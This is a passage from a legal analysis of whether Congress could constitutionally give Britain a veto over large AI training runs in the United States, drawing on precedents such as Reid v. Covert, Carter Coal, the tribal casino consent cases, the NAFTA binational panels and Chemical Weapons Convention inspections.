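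The list of sponsors is also weak evidence of whether senators thought such treaties were lawful. Sixty-four senators, including Bricker, sponsored the January 1953 proposal, which did contain the ban. They may have feared that such treaties were lawful, or they may have wanted to write down a rule they believed already existed. The same proposal began by stating that no treaty could deny a constitutional right, and Brownell told them that this was already the law.

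Brownell's testimony is better evidence, at least of what the Eisenhower administration thought. He called the section on constitutional rights unnecessary, but he said the foreign-control clause could destroy useful agreements, which suggests he considered those agreements valid. However, he was arguing against the amendment and had reason to make its effects sound alarming. Many of his warnings were also only about what the clause "might" do.

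He told the senators that the federal system "did not contemplate" treaties on exclusively domestic matters, so he was not defending foreign control over anything a treaty happened to mention. He also quoted with approval the late Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who thought that a formerly local matter could become so closely tied to international ones that a treaty had to cover both. A model trained in Texas arguably fits that description if people can use it anywhere in the world, but much less so if it never leaves one company's building there.

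### Reid v. Covert

The Supreme Court soon gave Bricker's supporters part of what they wanted. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, and Dorothy Smith had killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Both women were civilians, but American military courts convicted them of murder under a statute that covered civilians accompanying the armed forces abroad. An executive agreement with Britain allowed these courts to try such cases there.

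The Court at first upheld the trials, then heard the cases again and reversed itself in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, concluded that the Constitution guaranteed the women a jury trial in an ordinary civilian court. The agreement with Britain did not change this, he wrote, because no agreement could give a branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". The Constitution's prohibitions "cannot be nullified by the Executive or by the Executive and the Senate combined".

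Black also answered the doubt Holmes had raised about the Supremacy Clause. Black said its drafters used different words for treaties to keep those made before the Constitution in force, especially the 1783 peace treaty with Britain. Brownell had given senators much the same explanation in 1953. Black saw no conflict with *Holland* because the bird treaty had not violated any specific provision of the Constitution.

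Two more justices agreed that the convictions could not stand, but only because the crimes were punishable by death. Only four of the eight justices who took part therefore supported Black's broader reasoning. Later Supreme Court opinions have quoted it with approval, and few lawyers would now argue that a treaty can cancel the right to a jury.

It is less clear how far *Reid* applies to rules about which officials hold power, but one of Black's arguments seems to cover them too. He reasoned that if a treaty could override the Constitution, the President and the Senate could in effect amend it without the state approval that Article V requires. A treaty that ignored the Appointments Clause would do this as much as one that abolished juries.

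The law professor John Yoo took this view in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), relying on *Reid* to argue that the Appointments Clause limits what a treaty can let international chemical weapons inspectors do. He admitted that the Supreme Court's record in foreign relations is "littered with cases", including *Holland*, in which it arguably stretched the law to save an agreement from a structural objection.

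Yoo's reading of *Reid* is persuasive, and it means that a treaty is not exempt from the Appointments Clause or the limits on delegation. If Congress could not pass a statute letting a British office switch off chips in Texas, the Senate could not make the scheme constitutional by approving a treaty with the same terms. But a challenger would still have to show that those rules forbid the scheme. That is harder to show than the violation in *Reid*, because the Constitution plainly requires juries in criminal trials but has no equally plain sentence about foreign governments exercising power inside the country.

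### Henkin on foreign inspectors

A year after *Reid*, Louis Henkin, a law professor who had spent ten years at the State Department, published *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*. He imagined a treaty under which the United States would limit certain weapons and let inspectors check that it had done so. *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law* (Partan, 1965) summarises Henkin's assumptions. The inspectors might be foreigners who answered to an international organisation or a foreign government. They would need access to factories as well as military bases, and they might demand reports from companies and examine company records.

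Henkin thought the Constitution allowed most of this. He found no serious obstacle in the objections based on state militias, the right to bear arms or private property. Federal law already restricted narcotics, liquor, firearms and filled milk, a cheap substitute for whole milk. Businesses lost money under such laws, but the Supreme Court had become very reluctant to treat those losses as a violation of their rights. He also pointed out that the treaty could not bind the country forever, because Congress would keep its power to pass a conflicting law.

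According to *Henkin*, Stein's (1961) review of the book, Henkin treated private homes differently, concluding that inspecting one without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment. He thought that effective arms control could do without such searches. He also expected Congress to pass several supporting laws before inspections began. One would protect people and companies against damage or loss if inspectors abused their access. Others would define the inspectors' privileges and immunities, and give legal immunity to witnesses who might otherwise refuse to answer for fear of incriminating themselves.

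A data center is a business, so on Henkin's analysis British inspectors could probably examine the Texas company's machines and records if Congress provided these protections. But inspection would only let Britain learn what the company was doing. To stop the run, Britain would need a power to regulate, and Henkin was much more cautious about giving foreigners that power over Americans.

According to Stein, Henkin thought that direct international regulation of citizens would raise "new and difficult issues". He preferred that the United States government answer to the international body and regulate Americans itself. He also doubted that arms-control plans would rely on international courts to try individual violators. Henkin was recommending a way to avoid the problem, and did not conclude that direct foreign regulation is unconstitutional.

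Official proposals also moved toward relying on national law. Baruch's agency would have licensed atomic activities itself, but by 1962 the American and Soviet plans for general disarmament both used national law to control individuals. Partan thought such a scheme raised no particular constitutional problem if Congress wrote the rules. But he saw why other countries might not trust it, since Congress could later repeal the rules and officials might fail to enforce them.

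Giving an international body more control could reassure those countries, but Partan warned that letting it make rules for American citizens might raise substantial constitutional questions, even if American institutions carried out the rules. He thought the Constitution quite possibly allowed the United States to join such an arrangement, but he recommended a constitutional amendment to remove the doubt.

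A consent condition would have American officials enforce someone else's decision, which is what worried him. In 1936 the Supreme Court had struck down a similar domestic law, which let some coal producers set binding terms for others.

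## Laws that let someone outside the federal government decide, 1936 to 2004

### Coal and tobacco

In 1935 Congress tried to end price wars and strikes in the coal industry by letting part of the industry write labour rules for the rest. Under the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act, companies producing more than two thirds of the nation's coal and more than half of the nation's miners could agree on maximum working hours. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages. The Act taxed every company's coal sales at 15 percent and refunded nine tenths of the tax to companies that chose to join the scheme.

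A shareholder sued to stop a coal company from joining the industry code created by the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the Act's labour rules, and its price controls fell with them. The Court reasoned partly that Congress had no power over working conditions in mines, a view it soon abandoned, but its objection to who held the power has lasted. It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would regulate. The Court held that this also violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law.

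The Court contrasted the coal companies with "an official or an official body, presumptively disinterested". A British ministry is an official body, which helps the case for an allied veto. It is harder to presume that the ministry is disinterested, because Britain has its own AI companies and its ministers want them to do well against American rivals.

The government had defended the coal law by arguing that the agreement among producers and miners was simply the event that brought Congress's rule into effect. Supporters of a consent condition can draw the same kind of argument from *The Brig Aurora*. Chief Justice Hughes rejected the government's argument in a separate opinion, writing that if the orders of private people could count as "events", Congress could hand law-making to anyone it liked and no limit on delegation would remain. He wrote only for himself, so his reasoning does not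 bind other courts, but it is still the best short answer to the claim that a British refusal is just another event.

In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), Chief Justice Hughes wrote the Supreme Court's opinion upholding a law that gave private businesses a vote on federal regulation. The Tobacco Inspection Act let the Secretary of Agriculture require official inspection and grading at a tobacco auction market only if two thirds of the growers who voted were in favor. At the market in Oxford, North Carolina, 1,782 of the first 1,896 ballots supported inspection. Warehouse owners and auctioneers there sued. The Court held that the growers had received no legislative power because Congress had "merely placed a restriction upon its own regulation".

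The Court distinguished *Carter Coal* as a case in which a group of producers could make the law and force it on a minority. This overstates the difference somewhat, because growers who voted against inspection also had to accept it, and the warehouse owners had no vote. A more convincing difference is that the coal producers chose the working hours themselves, while the tobacco growers could only accept or refuse an inspection scheme that Congress and the Secretary had designed.

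*Currin* also mentioned two older cases about neighbors' consent. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago law that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the owners on the block agreed. In 1928 it struck down a Seattle law that required neighbors' consent for a home for elderly poor people. Chicago could have banned the billboards outright, so the owners were only lifting a valid ban. In Seattle, nobody had shown that the home would do any harm, and the neighbors could refuse for purely selfish reasons.

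A court would be much more comfortable with a British veto over large training runs if it saw the runs as harmful, like billboards, than if it saw them as harmless, like homes for the elderly. Congress could make the veto easier to defend by finding that such runs are dangerous and banning them unless Britain consents. But nearly any veto can be reworded as a ban with an exception, so a judge might reasonably want evidence that Congress really would have banned the runs.

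Congress rewrote the coal law in 1937. Under the new version, about twenty district boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. An Arkansas company complained that Congress had again given its power to the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court replied that the commission, "not the code authorities, determines the prices", and called the scheme "unquestionably valid". Companies were still under heavy pressure to join, because those outside the scheme faced a tax of 19.5 percent, but a federal body now made the binding choice. The Court relied on the same idea when it upheld a telephone subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

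There are two fairly safe ways to involve outsiders. They may give advice or write proposals if a final US decision-maker can reject or change what they submit. They may also decide whether a rule takes effect if Congress or a federal agency has already written the full rule.

The first arrangement would give Britain no veto. The second might, but *Currin* is an imperfect precedent for it. The growers in *Currin* were voting on a burden they would bear themselves, while Britain would be deciding what someone else could do. A no vote by the growers also left their market free of regulation, whereas a refusal by Britain would leave the Texas company under a ban.

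### A governor's consent to a casino

Two disputes over tribal casinos are closer on both points. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 bans most gambling on land that the federal government later acquires in trust for a tribe. One exception applies if the Secretary of the Interior finds that a casino would benefit the tribe without harming the surrounding community, "but only if the Governor of the State" agrees.

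The Siletz tribes wanted a casino on 16 acres near Salem, Oregon, 50 miles from their reservation. The Secretary of the Interior found in their favor in November 1992 but turned them down because the governor refused to agree. In 2001 the same thing happened to three Wisconsin tribes that hoped to convert a struggling greyhound track near Minneapolis into a casino. Governor Scott McCallum wrote that Wisconsin already had seventeen casinos and that another would not serve the public interest. Each governor blocked a project that the Secretary had found in favor of, as Britain would be doing to the Texas company.

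Federal appeals courts upheld the governors' power both times, first in the Ninth Circuit's *Confederated Tribes of Siletz Indians of Oregon v. United States* (1997). The trial judge had thought the governor's "veto" interfered with the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out. The appeals court disagreed because the Constitution gives Congress control of federal property and Indian affairs. Congress had delegated some of its power to acquire land to the Secretary, and could attach a condition to that delegation. It did not matter that the governor acted after the Secretary, since no casino could open until both had agreed.

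In the second decision, *Lac Courte Oreilles Band of Indians v. U.S.* (2004), the Seventh Circuit discussed presidential control at more length. The Wisconsin tribes relied on *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court stopped a single house of Congress from cancelling the Attorney General's decisions to suspend deportations. The appeals court answered that Congress had already given the Attorney General full power to make those decisions and was taking it back. Under the casino law, the Secretary has no power to allow a casino until the governor agrees, so the governor's refusal takes nothing away from the executive branch.

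The tribes' other main precedent was *Printz v. United States* (1997). Congress had required local police to run background checks on gun buyers, and the Supreme Court objected partly because the President had no real control over the people doing the work. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that governors do not carry out the casino law. A governor who wants a casino cannot override the Secretary's opposition to it.

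The tribes also complained that Congress had given the governors no standard to follow. The court in *Lac Courte Oreilles* considered this irrelevant because a governor who refuses leaves Congress's own ban in force. It quoted a 1994 decision in which another appeals court let a private body hold a veto, under a federal law that banned certain off-track bets unless the racing association hosting the race consented.

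Neither court thought the governors were officers of the United States. The governors act only occasionally, on one application at a time, do not enforce the gambling law, and owe their jobs to state voters and constitutions. The Ninth Circuit added that a statute allowing a governor to have land taken into trust "would no doubt run afoul of the Appointments Clause". An outsider may therefore withhold consent but may not direct the federal government to act. A consent condition for training runs would be permitted, but a British power to order American officials to shut down a data center would not.

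Some of this reasoning applies well to a British minister, whose post, salary and duties all come from British law and who would not be enforcing anything in Texas. But the courts also relied on the fact that a governor would rarely use the power, and a minister who reviewed every large American training run would use it regularly.

Accountability to voters is a bigger problem. The Wisconsin tribes cited *Carter Coal* and argued that the governor was a competitor, because the state ran its own lottery. The Seventh Circuit replied that governors answer to voters and will be "motivated to maximize the public good". It also described the governor as the "proper spokesperson" for land that was still under the state's jurisdiction. Oregonians who wanted the casino could also elect another governor. Britain's ministers answer to voters in Britain, so the Texas company's employees would have no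 vote for or against the minister who stopped their work.

A court in Texas would not have to follow either decision, because Texas is in a different federal circuit. A judge there could accept both rulings on governors and still conclude that their reasoning does not apply to a foreign government, which has no American voters.

### Foreign consent to waste exports

Congress has given foreign governments this kind of consent power over hazardous waste exports from the United States. Since November 1986, section 3017 of the main federal waste statute has barred anyone from exporting hazardous waste unless the receiving country's government has consented in writing and the shipment follows the terms of that consent. An agreement between the two governments can replace consent to individual shipments.

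Under the current regulations, in the eCFR's *Exports of hazardous waste*, a factory in Ohio that wants to send hazardous waste to a treatment plant abroad must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 60 days before the first shipment. The American government passes the details to the receiving country and any country the waste will cross, and the statute requires it to ask the receiving government to consent or object in writing. If all these countries consent, EPA sends the exporter a letter recording this, which counts as an export license under customs paperwork rules. If any of them objects or withdraws its consent, EPA tells the exporter, and the regulations give the agency no power to overrule that decision.

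A country can also approve a particular recycling plant in advance. The exporter's notice may then cover three years of shipments instead of one year, and is due only ten days before the first shipment. Allies could approve certain American data centers in advance too, which would make a consent condition less burdensome.

The foreign government has to know what it is agreeing to. EPA's inspector general once found that exporters had given "virtually meaningless descriptions" of how the receiving country should handle their waste. A British official deciding on a training run from a company's own summary could also lack useful information.

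The waste law is a useful model for drafting a consent condition, and it shows that Congress is willing to make an American company wait for a foreign government's answer. But the waste is going to that government's territory, and a country can refuse a shipment at its own border regardless of American law. Congress was mostly helping other countries enforce a right they already had. Britain has no such right over computers in Texas. The Ohio factory can also look for a way to treat its waste at home if the foreign government refuses, whereas an allied veto would stop the Texas company from training its model at home. The closest AI equivalent would be a law against sending an American model to Britain without British consent, which few people would call a foreign veto over domestic activity.

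### Foreign wildlife law in American courts

Foreign governments can also affect what counts as a crime in the United States by changing their own laws. Congress passed the Lacey Act in 1900 to help states catch poachers who went home to another state. The Act now also makes it a federal crime to import animals or plants taken in violation of another country's law. If Honduras forbids fishermen to catch undersized lobsters, an American who knowingly imports those lobsters can be prosecuted in the United States.

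Defendants have argued that the Lacey Act lets foreign legislatures write American criminal law. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), as did the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Lee* (1991). Both courts reasoned that Congress had not delegated anything, because Congress itself decided to keep illegally taken wildlife out of American commerce and set the penalties. Foreign law only helps to identify the wildlife that the ban covers.

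In *The Constitutional Problems Raised by Domestic Convictions for Foreign Crimes*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Larkin (2015) took the opposite view. He argued that Congress gave foreign governments no principle to follow. The Act covers the laws of dictatorships as well as democracies, minor regulations as well as statutes, and laws that did not exist when Congress last amended it. It does not require anyone to translate these laws into English. He noted that one appeals court had even held that the foreign law need not be valid in the country that adopted it.

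Larkin also objected that foreign officials help define a federal crime without having been appointed under Article II. He further argued that the Fifth Amendment, as *Carter Coal* applied it, bars Congress from giving government power to people who are not accountable to Americans.

His argument about standards assumes that Congress has delegated power, which is the point in dispute, because Congress needs to provide a standard only when it delegates. The Appointments Clause objection is also weak if the casino decisions are right, since a Honduran official writing fishing rules acts under Honduran law. But he is right to worry about foreign rules made after Congress acts. An American importer can become a criminal because a ministry abroad changed a rule last month, and the reply that Congress decided this in advance is a little glib.

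If courts adopted Larkin's position, they would almost certainly strike down an allied veto, because it would give foreign officials more direct power over Americans than the Lacey Act does. The appeals court decisions offer much weaker support for upholding a veto. Honduras makes rules for everyone who fishes in its own waters, much as France set its own trade policy in *The Brig Aurora*, whereas with a veto Britain would be judging one company's work in Texas.

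### International drug schedules

International drug control gives foreign governments more influence over conduct inside the United States. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that the United States joined in 1967, requires its members to control the drugs on its lists. A member country or the World Health Organization can propose a change to the lists. The World Health Organization then studies the drug and makes a recommendation. The United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 governments, accepts or rejects the recommendation by a simple majority of the members voting. Its decision binds each country once that country receives notice. Any member country can ask another United Nations body to review the decision within 90 days, but after that there is no appeal.

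The treaty is not self-executing, so the vote does not change American law by itself. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 gives the vote domestic effect. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules, and the government must normally make detailed findings and follow a public procedure before adding a drug. But if the treaty requires control of a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order", without those findings or that procedure, placing it in whichever schedule seems most appropriate for meeting the obligation.

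For example, the United Nations added AH-7921, a synthetic opioid, to the treaty's lists in 2015. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which exercises the Attorney General's power, then put it in Schedule I, the strictest category, and explained that the treaty obliged the United States to control it. Possessing the drug without authorization was then a federal crime.

In 2023 two American drug policy lawyers argued that this provision is unconstitutional. They wrote that international bodies can start a process that creates new crimes for Americans, even though American voters cannot remove the people who vote in those bodies and the drug agency cannot refuse to act. They compared the provision with the private delegation in *Carter Coal*.

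A commission of governments acting under a Senate-approved treaty is not a private body. American officials also keep some discretion. In a 1977 case about cannabis, the D.C. Circuit read the treaty as setting a minimum level of control, so officials still had to choose among the schedules that met that minimum.

Even so, the critics have found a real weakness. The law does not follow *Adkins*, because the Attorney General cannot decide to leave the drug uncontrolled. It does not fit *Currin* very well either. Congress wrote the penalties, but the commission's vote adds a new substance to the list they cover. A defender has to treat that vote as an event that triggers Congress's rule, and that argument is open to Hughes's 1936 objection.

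The arrangement has operated for more than half a century, which is good evidence that Congress and successive presidents have been willing to let a foreign majority trigger legal duties inside the United States. But like the earlier drug protocol that Brownell defended in 1953, it is a better precedent for a committee that lists dangerous kinds of training run than for one that rules on a particular company.

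### What an agency may accept without Congress

All these arrangements rest on a statute. *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) is a serious obstacle to an administration that wants to save time by using a regulation instead, such as one in which the Commerce Department promises to follow Britain's decisions on training runs. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of the challenges to federal agencies, decided the case.

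A 1996 law required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors whose business would be impaired without them. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to decide when that was the case. The commission made a general finding that competitors needed access to the switches that route calls for homes and small businesses, but it let state regulators decide market by market whether the finding was right.

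The court held that the commission could not do this. When Congress gives a power to an agency, courts presume that the agency's head may pass it down to subordinates, but the agency needs clear evidence that Congress meant to let it pass the power to outsiders, "private or sovereign". The court's practical reasons were that the public finds it harder to know whom to blame when an outsider makes the decision, and that an outsider may have different goals from the agency's.

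Outsiders may still collect facts for an agency, and they may advise it if the agency makes the final decision itself and does not just approve whatever they recommend. An agency may also require another body's permission before granting its own, if the two decisions are reasonably connected. The court gave the example of a federal seashore where drivers needed a permit from a neighboring town before they could get a federal one.

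The Commerce Department could therefore ask British experts to test a company's safety plans and give their views great weight, but it would have trouble describing a British veto as a reasonable condition. The town's permit was one requirement among others for driving on the beach, whereas the state telephone regulators were deciding almost the entire question that Congress had given to the commission. If a statute told Commerce to decide whether a training run was too dangerous, a rule making Britain's answer final would look much more like the telephone case. A court would probably be more suspicious of a foreign ministry than of state regulators, who are at least American officials.

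*U.S. Telecom* concerned what Congress had authorized, so Congress could remove the obstacle with a new statute. The decision did not settle whether the Constitution would allow that statute. Congress had already raised that question in 1988, when it let panels with Canadian members review American decisions on import duties.

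## Trade panels, weapons inspectors and foreign commanders, 1988 to 1998

### How the trade panels work

The panels grew out of a free trade agreement that the United States and Canada negotiated in the 1980s. Canadians worried about two kinds of American import duty. An antidumping duty applies when a foreign company sells goods in the United States for less than their fair value, and a countervailing duty offsets a foreign government's subsidy. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for Respondents*, which defended the panels in a later lawsuit, Canadians feared that American officials would treat their regional development and welfare programs as subsidies, and that political pressure was making American decisions unpredictable. The United States also had a complaint, because Canadian courts could not review some of Canada's decisions on these duties.

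Two American agencies decide whether to impose the duties. The Commerce Department determines whether the imports are dumped or subsidized, and the International Trade Commission determines whether they have harmed or threaten to harm an American industry. A party who disagrees with the result can normally appeal to the Court of International Trade, whose judges have the tenure that Article III guarantees, and then to a federal appeals court.

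The 1988 agreement lets a party to the agency's proceedings on Canadian goods have a binational panel review the decision, and American courts then generally lose the power to review it. An American company that would rather go to court must first give notice, so that the Canadian side can ask for a panel instead. NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement that added Mexico, continued the system.

A panel has five members. Each government names two from a roster of trade experts and may reject up to four of the other's candidates without giving a reason. If the governments cannot agree on the fifth member, they draw lots to decide which of them chooses. Canada can therefore choose three of the five members in a case about American duties. The United States Trade Representative, who runs trade policy for the President, picks the American candidates, and the Senate does not confirm them. Panelists may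 not take instructions from any government, and they are paid only for the cases they hear.

The panel applies the law of the importing country, so a panel reviewing American duties uses American statutes and court decisions. It can uphold the agency's decision or send it back. If the panel sends it back, the agency must take action "not inconsistent with" the ruling, and the same panel checks the result. Governments, but not companies, may ask a committee of three current or former judges to overturn a ruling because of gross misconduct, a serious breach of procedure or a clear excess of authority. They must also prove that the fault affected the decision and threatens the integrity of the system.

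The Jay Treaty's claims commissioners decided how much each government owed to private claimants from the other country. A trade panel, by contrast, can rule that an American agency has misapplied American law, and no American official can overrule the panel's decision.

### The lumber dispute

This power was used in a dispute over softwood lumber. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, Executive Committee v. United States of America* (2006), an association of American producers complained in 2001 that Canadian provinces were charging their own lumber companies too little for timber on public land. Commerce found dumping and subsidies in April 2002. The commission found in May that the imports threatened American producers, and the duties took effect.

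The Canadians asked for a panel to review the commission's finding. The panel, made up of three Americans and two Canadians, sent the case back several times, and on August 31, 2004 it instructed the commission to find that the evidence did not show a threat. The commission did so ten days later. The US government then appealed to a committee of judges, arguing among other things that one of the American panelists, a private lawyer, had a conflict of interest because of another case before the commission. The committee, made up of two Canadians and one American, unanimously upheld the panel in August 2005.

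A federal agency reversed its own finding on the orders of five people whom the President could neither overrule nor dismiss. The lumber producers sued the following month. According to FreightWaves' *Constitutionality of NAFTA dispute settlement system challenged*, they argued that the Constitution did not let the panels make the final decision on how American trade law applied.

### The arguments over the panels

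The producers claimed that the panelists were officers of the United States and had not been properly appointed. The Department of Justice pointed out that opponents of the Jay Treaty had made the same complaint about its commissioners. Alexander Hamilton had replied in 1796 that they were "not in a strict sense OFFICERS" but arbitrators between two countries. In 1898 the Attorney General took the same view of an American commissioner who was to decide claims over British ships seized in the Bering Sea, because the job would end after a fixed list of claims had been dealt with.

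This is a strong defence of panelists who serve on one case at a time, but it would not help a permanent allied committee that ruled on training runs every month, because its American member, at least, would look a lot like an officer.

The producers also argued that Article III entitled them to a decision by a federal judge. The government answered that Congress had never needed to send customs disputes to judges. The Supreme Court had said so in 1929, and court review of antidumping and countervailing duties became widely available only in 1979. These duties involve public rights, which arise from a government program rather than from dealings between private citizens. Congress has more freedom to let bodies other than courts decide disputes about such rights.

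A lawyer for Britain could argue that a federal training permit is also a public right, but a judge would probably take the Texas company's interest more seriously than the lumber producers'. The government's case in the lumber dispute relied heavily on a 1933 Supreme Court decision that nobody has a "legal right to the maintenance of an existing rate or duty". The producers wanted Washington to keep taxing their competitors, and after the panel ended that advantage, they could still cut and sell as much American lumber as they liked. The Texas company would be asking to use its own chips in its own building.

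The producers also complained of bias. They argued that Canadian panelists might favor an industry that mattered so much to Canada, and that panelists in private practice might have other clients with cases before the same agencies. The government replied that the lumber panel's orders had all been unanimous, and that the Supreme Court had let employees of private insurers make final decisions on some Medicare claims. It also stressed the code of conduct and the ban on instructions from governments. An allied veto would have no such protection, because the British minister making the decision would be part of the British government.

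As historical precedent, the Justice Department cited a count of at least 249 instances between the Jay Treaty and the Second World War in which international tribunals decided private claims, many of them involving the United States. The producers said that none of these arrangements had let a mixed tribunal decide private Americans' rights under American law without their consent. The government's best counterexample was a 1935 agreement with Canada over a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes had drifted into Washington State. A mixed tribunal decided the damage claims, partly under American law.

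The smelter case shows that the producers' claim was too broad. But that tribunal was deciding what Canada should pay for harm from a Canadian business, while the trade panels reviewed American agencies' decisions about American industries. The panels therefore had less precedent than the government admitted.

### The fallback clause

Congress evidently doubted that the panels' binding power would survive in court, because it wrote a fallback into the statute. If a court strikes down the rule that agencies must follow the panels, the President may "accept, as a whole" a panel's decision. The agencies must then carry it out, and no court may review the President's choice. In 1988 Ronald Reagan signed an order accepting all panel decisions in advance, in case the fallback ever took effect. Bill Clinton did the same for NAFTA in 1993.

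The Department of Justice described the clause as turning panel decisions into recommendations that the President was free to adopt. The President would then formally make the final decision. But a President who accepts every decision in advance exercises little judgment, and courts dislike officials who simply approve whatever an outsider recommends. The lumber producers objected to the advance acceptance, and the government replied only that the court had no jurisdiction to consider it. The government could also have argued that a President who disliked the panels could easily revoke the executive order and review their decisions before accepting them.

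Congress could put a similar clause in a law on training runs. Britain's refusal would bind the Commerce Department, but if the courts struck that down, the refusal would become advice the President could accept. The law would survive, but Britain would lose the guarantee it had bargained for. Allied negotiators would want to know in advance how likely that loss was.

### Two lawsuits and no ruling

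Congress also made it hard to get a ruling on whether the panel system itself is constitutional. Only a party to a panel case may bring that claim, and it must do so in the D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to hear it, within 30 days after the panel finishes.

The American Coalition for Competitive Trade sued without meeting those conditions. The court dismissed the case, *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton*, in November 1997 in an opinion by Judge Wald. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) explains that the group lacked standing, the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue in federal court. The group also admitted that it had not first taken the steps the statute required.

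The lumber producers had taken part in a panel case and had plainly been harmed by it. Their challenge reached oral argument, but then the United States and Canada settled the whole lumber dispute with the producers' support, and Washington permanently revoked the duties. The producers still wanted a ruling because they expected to face another panel when the settlement expired. They also thought Canada would be less likely to abandon the settlement if it could no longer count on a panel they considered biased.

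In December 2006 the D.C. Circuit dismissed this case as well. The statute allowed a constitutional challenge only "regarding a determination", which meant an agency's finding on dumping, subsidies or injury. The settlement had eliminated the commission's finding, so the judges held that no determination remained to support the challenge. They did not discuss whether the panels were constitutional.

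A dispute over an allied veto could end the same way. If the Texas company sued, Britain might withdraw its objection to that one run and keep its veto for the next. Ordinary rules sometimes let a court continue a case after the other side backs down, so the company would be in a better position than the lumber producers unless Congress copied the trade statute's narrow wording.

No court has ruled on the panels since. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, still described the constitutionality of giving federal power to international bodies as unsettled. When the three countries replaced NAFTA with the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement in 2020, American negotiators tried to drop the panels, but Canada insisted on keeping them. The new agreement runs until 2036 unless the members extend it, and a country can leave sooner with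 six months' notice. The members could agree to an extension at the joint review due in July 2026, but the agreement and its panels would not end if they didn't.

The panels have operated for more than three decades with the support of Congress and presidents of both parties. This is fairly good evidence that the Constitution permits foreign members to help decide whether an American agency has followed American law. It is weaker evidence that the Constitution permits a foreign veto, because the panelists must apply legal standards that Congress wrote and explain their decisions in writing, while a British minister with an unrestricted power to refuse would not have to do either.

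### International inspectors in American chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in April 1997, allows international inspectors to enter private plants, whereas Canadian trade panelists never had to enter American sawmills.

The convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and such weapons are easy to hide. Yoo explained that someone can make mustard gas in a vat from two common industrial chemicals, and that a laboratory of 1,600 square feet could produce a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year. Ordinary factories can switch to making weapons and back, so the inspectors have to visit civilian plants. A congressional office estimated that about 10,000 American sites might qualify for inspection. Governments trying to check on AI would have a similar problem, since a data center can run a harmless program one week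 and a dangerous one the next.

The convention created an organization with its own staff, the Technical Secretariat, which chooses sites for routine inspections and sends the inspectors. Any member country can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any location in another member country, whether or not the location has any connection to chemicals. An executive council of member governments can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and only if the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

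Once inside, inspectors may question employees, read records, and take samples and photographs. American officials may accompany them but not obstruct them. The convention lets a government consider its constitutional rules on searches and property when arranging access for a challenge inspection, as long as it doesn't use them to hide a violation.

### Yoo against the Justice Department

Yoo argued that these inspectors exercise significant authority under American law and so must be officers of the United States. His strongest evidence was a bill then before Congress that would have carried out the convention and made it illegal to refuse the inspectors entry. Federal agents get their power to enter factories from the same kind of law. If an agent abuses that power, voters can complain to Congress, which can cut the agency's budget, and the President can have the agent dismissed. No one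 in the U.S. government could dismiss an inspector from the Secretariat or overrule the Secretariat's choice of plant.

The Justice Department told a Senate hearing in 1996 that the Appointments Clause covers only people who already hold a position in the federal government. Yoo thought this theory made the Clause absurdly easy to avoid. Under it, he wrote, Congress could have escaped the Supreme Court's 1976 ruling on the election commissioners by giving their powers to Common Cause, a private campaign group.

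That is a good example, but it proves less than he wanted. Giving federal election powers to Common Cause would very likely be an unlawful delegation to a private group, so Congress would gain little by avoiding the Appointments Clause.

Yoo's treatment of the old cases is also weak. The department relied partly on an 1890 decision about merchants whom customs officials hired to value imported goods in particular disputes. The Supreme Court held that these merchants were not officers. Yoo wrote that they had no independent authority, but their valuations were final for both the importer and the government. The better reading is that the Clause did not cover them because each worked on a single case.

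He is more persuasive about accountability. He does not object to state officials helping to enforce federal law, because they answer to voters in their own states and act under powers that their states gave them, while international inspectors do not answer to American voters.

Yoo suggested two ways to make the inspections constitutional. The Secretariat could sign voluntary agreements with plant owners, so that its right to enter came from a contract instead of a federal command. He conceded that this would not work well for challenge inspections, since an owner with something to hide would not sign. Alternatively, Congress could bar prosecutors from using the inspectors' findings against the owner, which would separate checking compliance with the treaty from enforcing criminal law.

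Voluntary agreements might suit AI better. A company could agree to let Britain approve its training runs in return for access to British customers or chips. Britain's power would then rest on the company's own promise, so the constitutional objections would be much weaker. They would be strong again if the US government forced the company to sign.

### The safeguards Congress added

When Yoo wrote, Congress was still debating warrants. The House bill he discussed provided a warrant procedure only for challenge inspections. The Senate had passed a version that required the government to get the owner's consent or an administrative warrant.

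The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, passed in October 1998, was closer to the Senate's approach. If the owner of a plant refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a judge, which does not require showing that the owner has done anything wrong. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

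The Act also lets the President deny any inspection that may threaten national security. It forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the United States and lets owners sue the US government for harm inspectors cause.

These changes answer much of Yoo's objection. An American judge must now approve an inspection when the owner objects, and the President can keep the inspectors out altogether. A refusal by either may put the United States in breach of the convention, which has no general exception for national security. Congress accepted that risk to keep the final decision with US officials.

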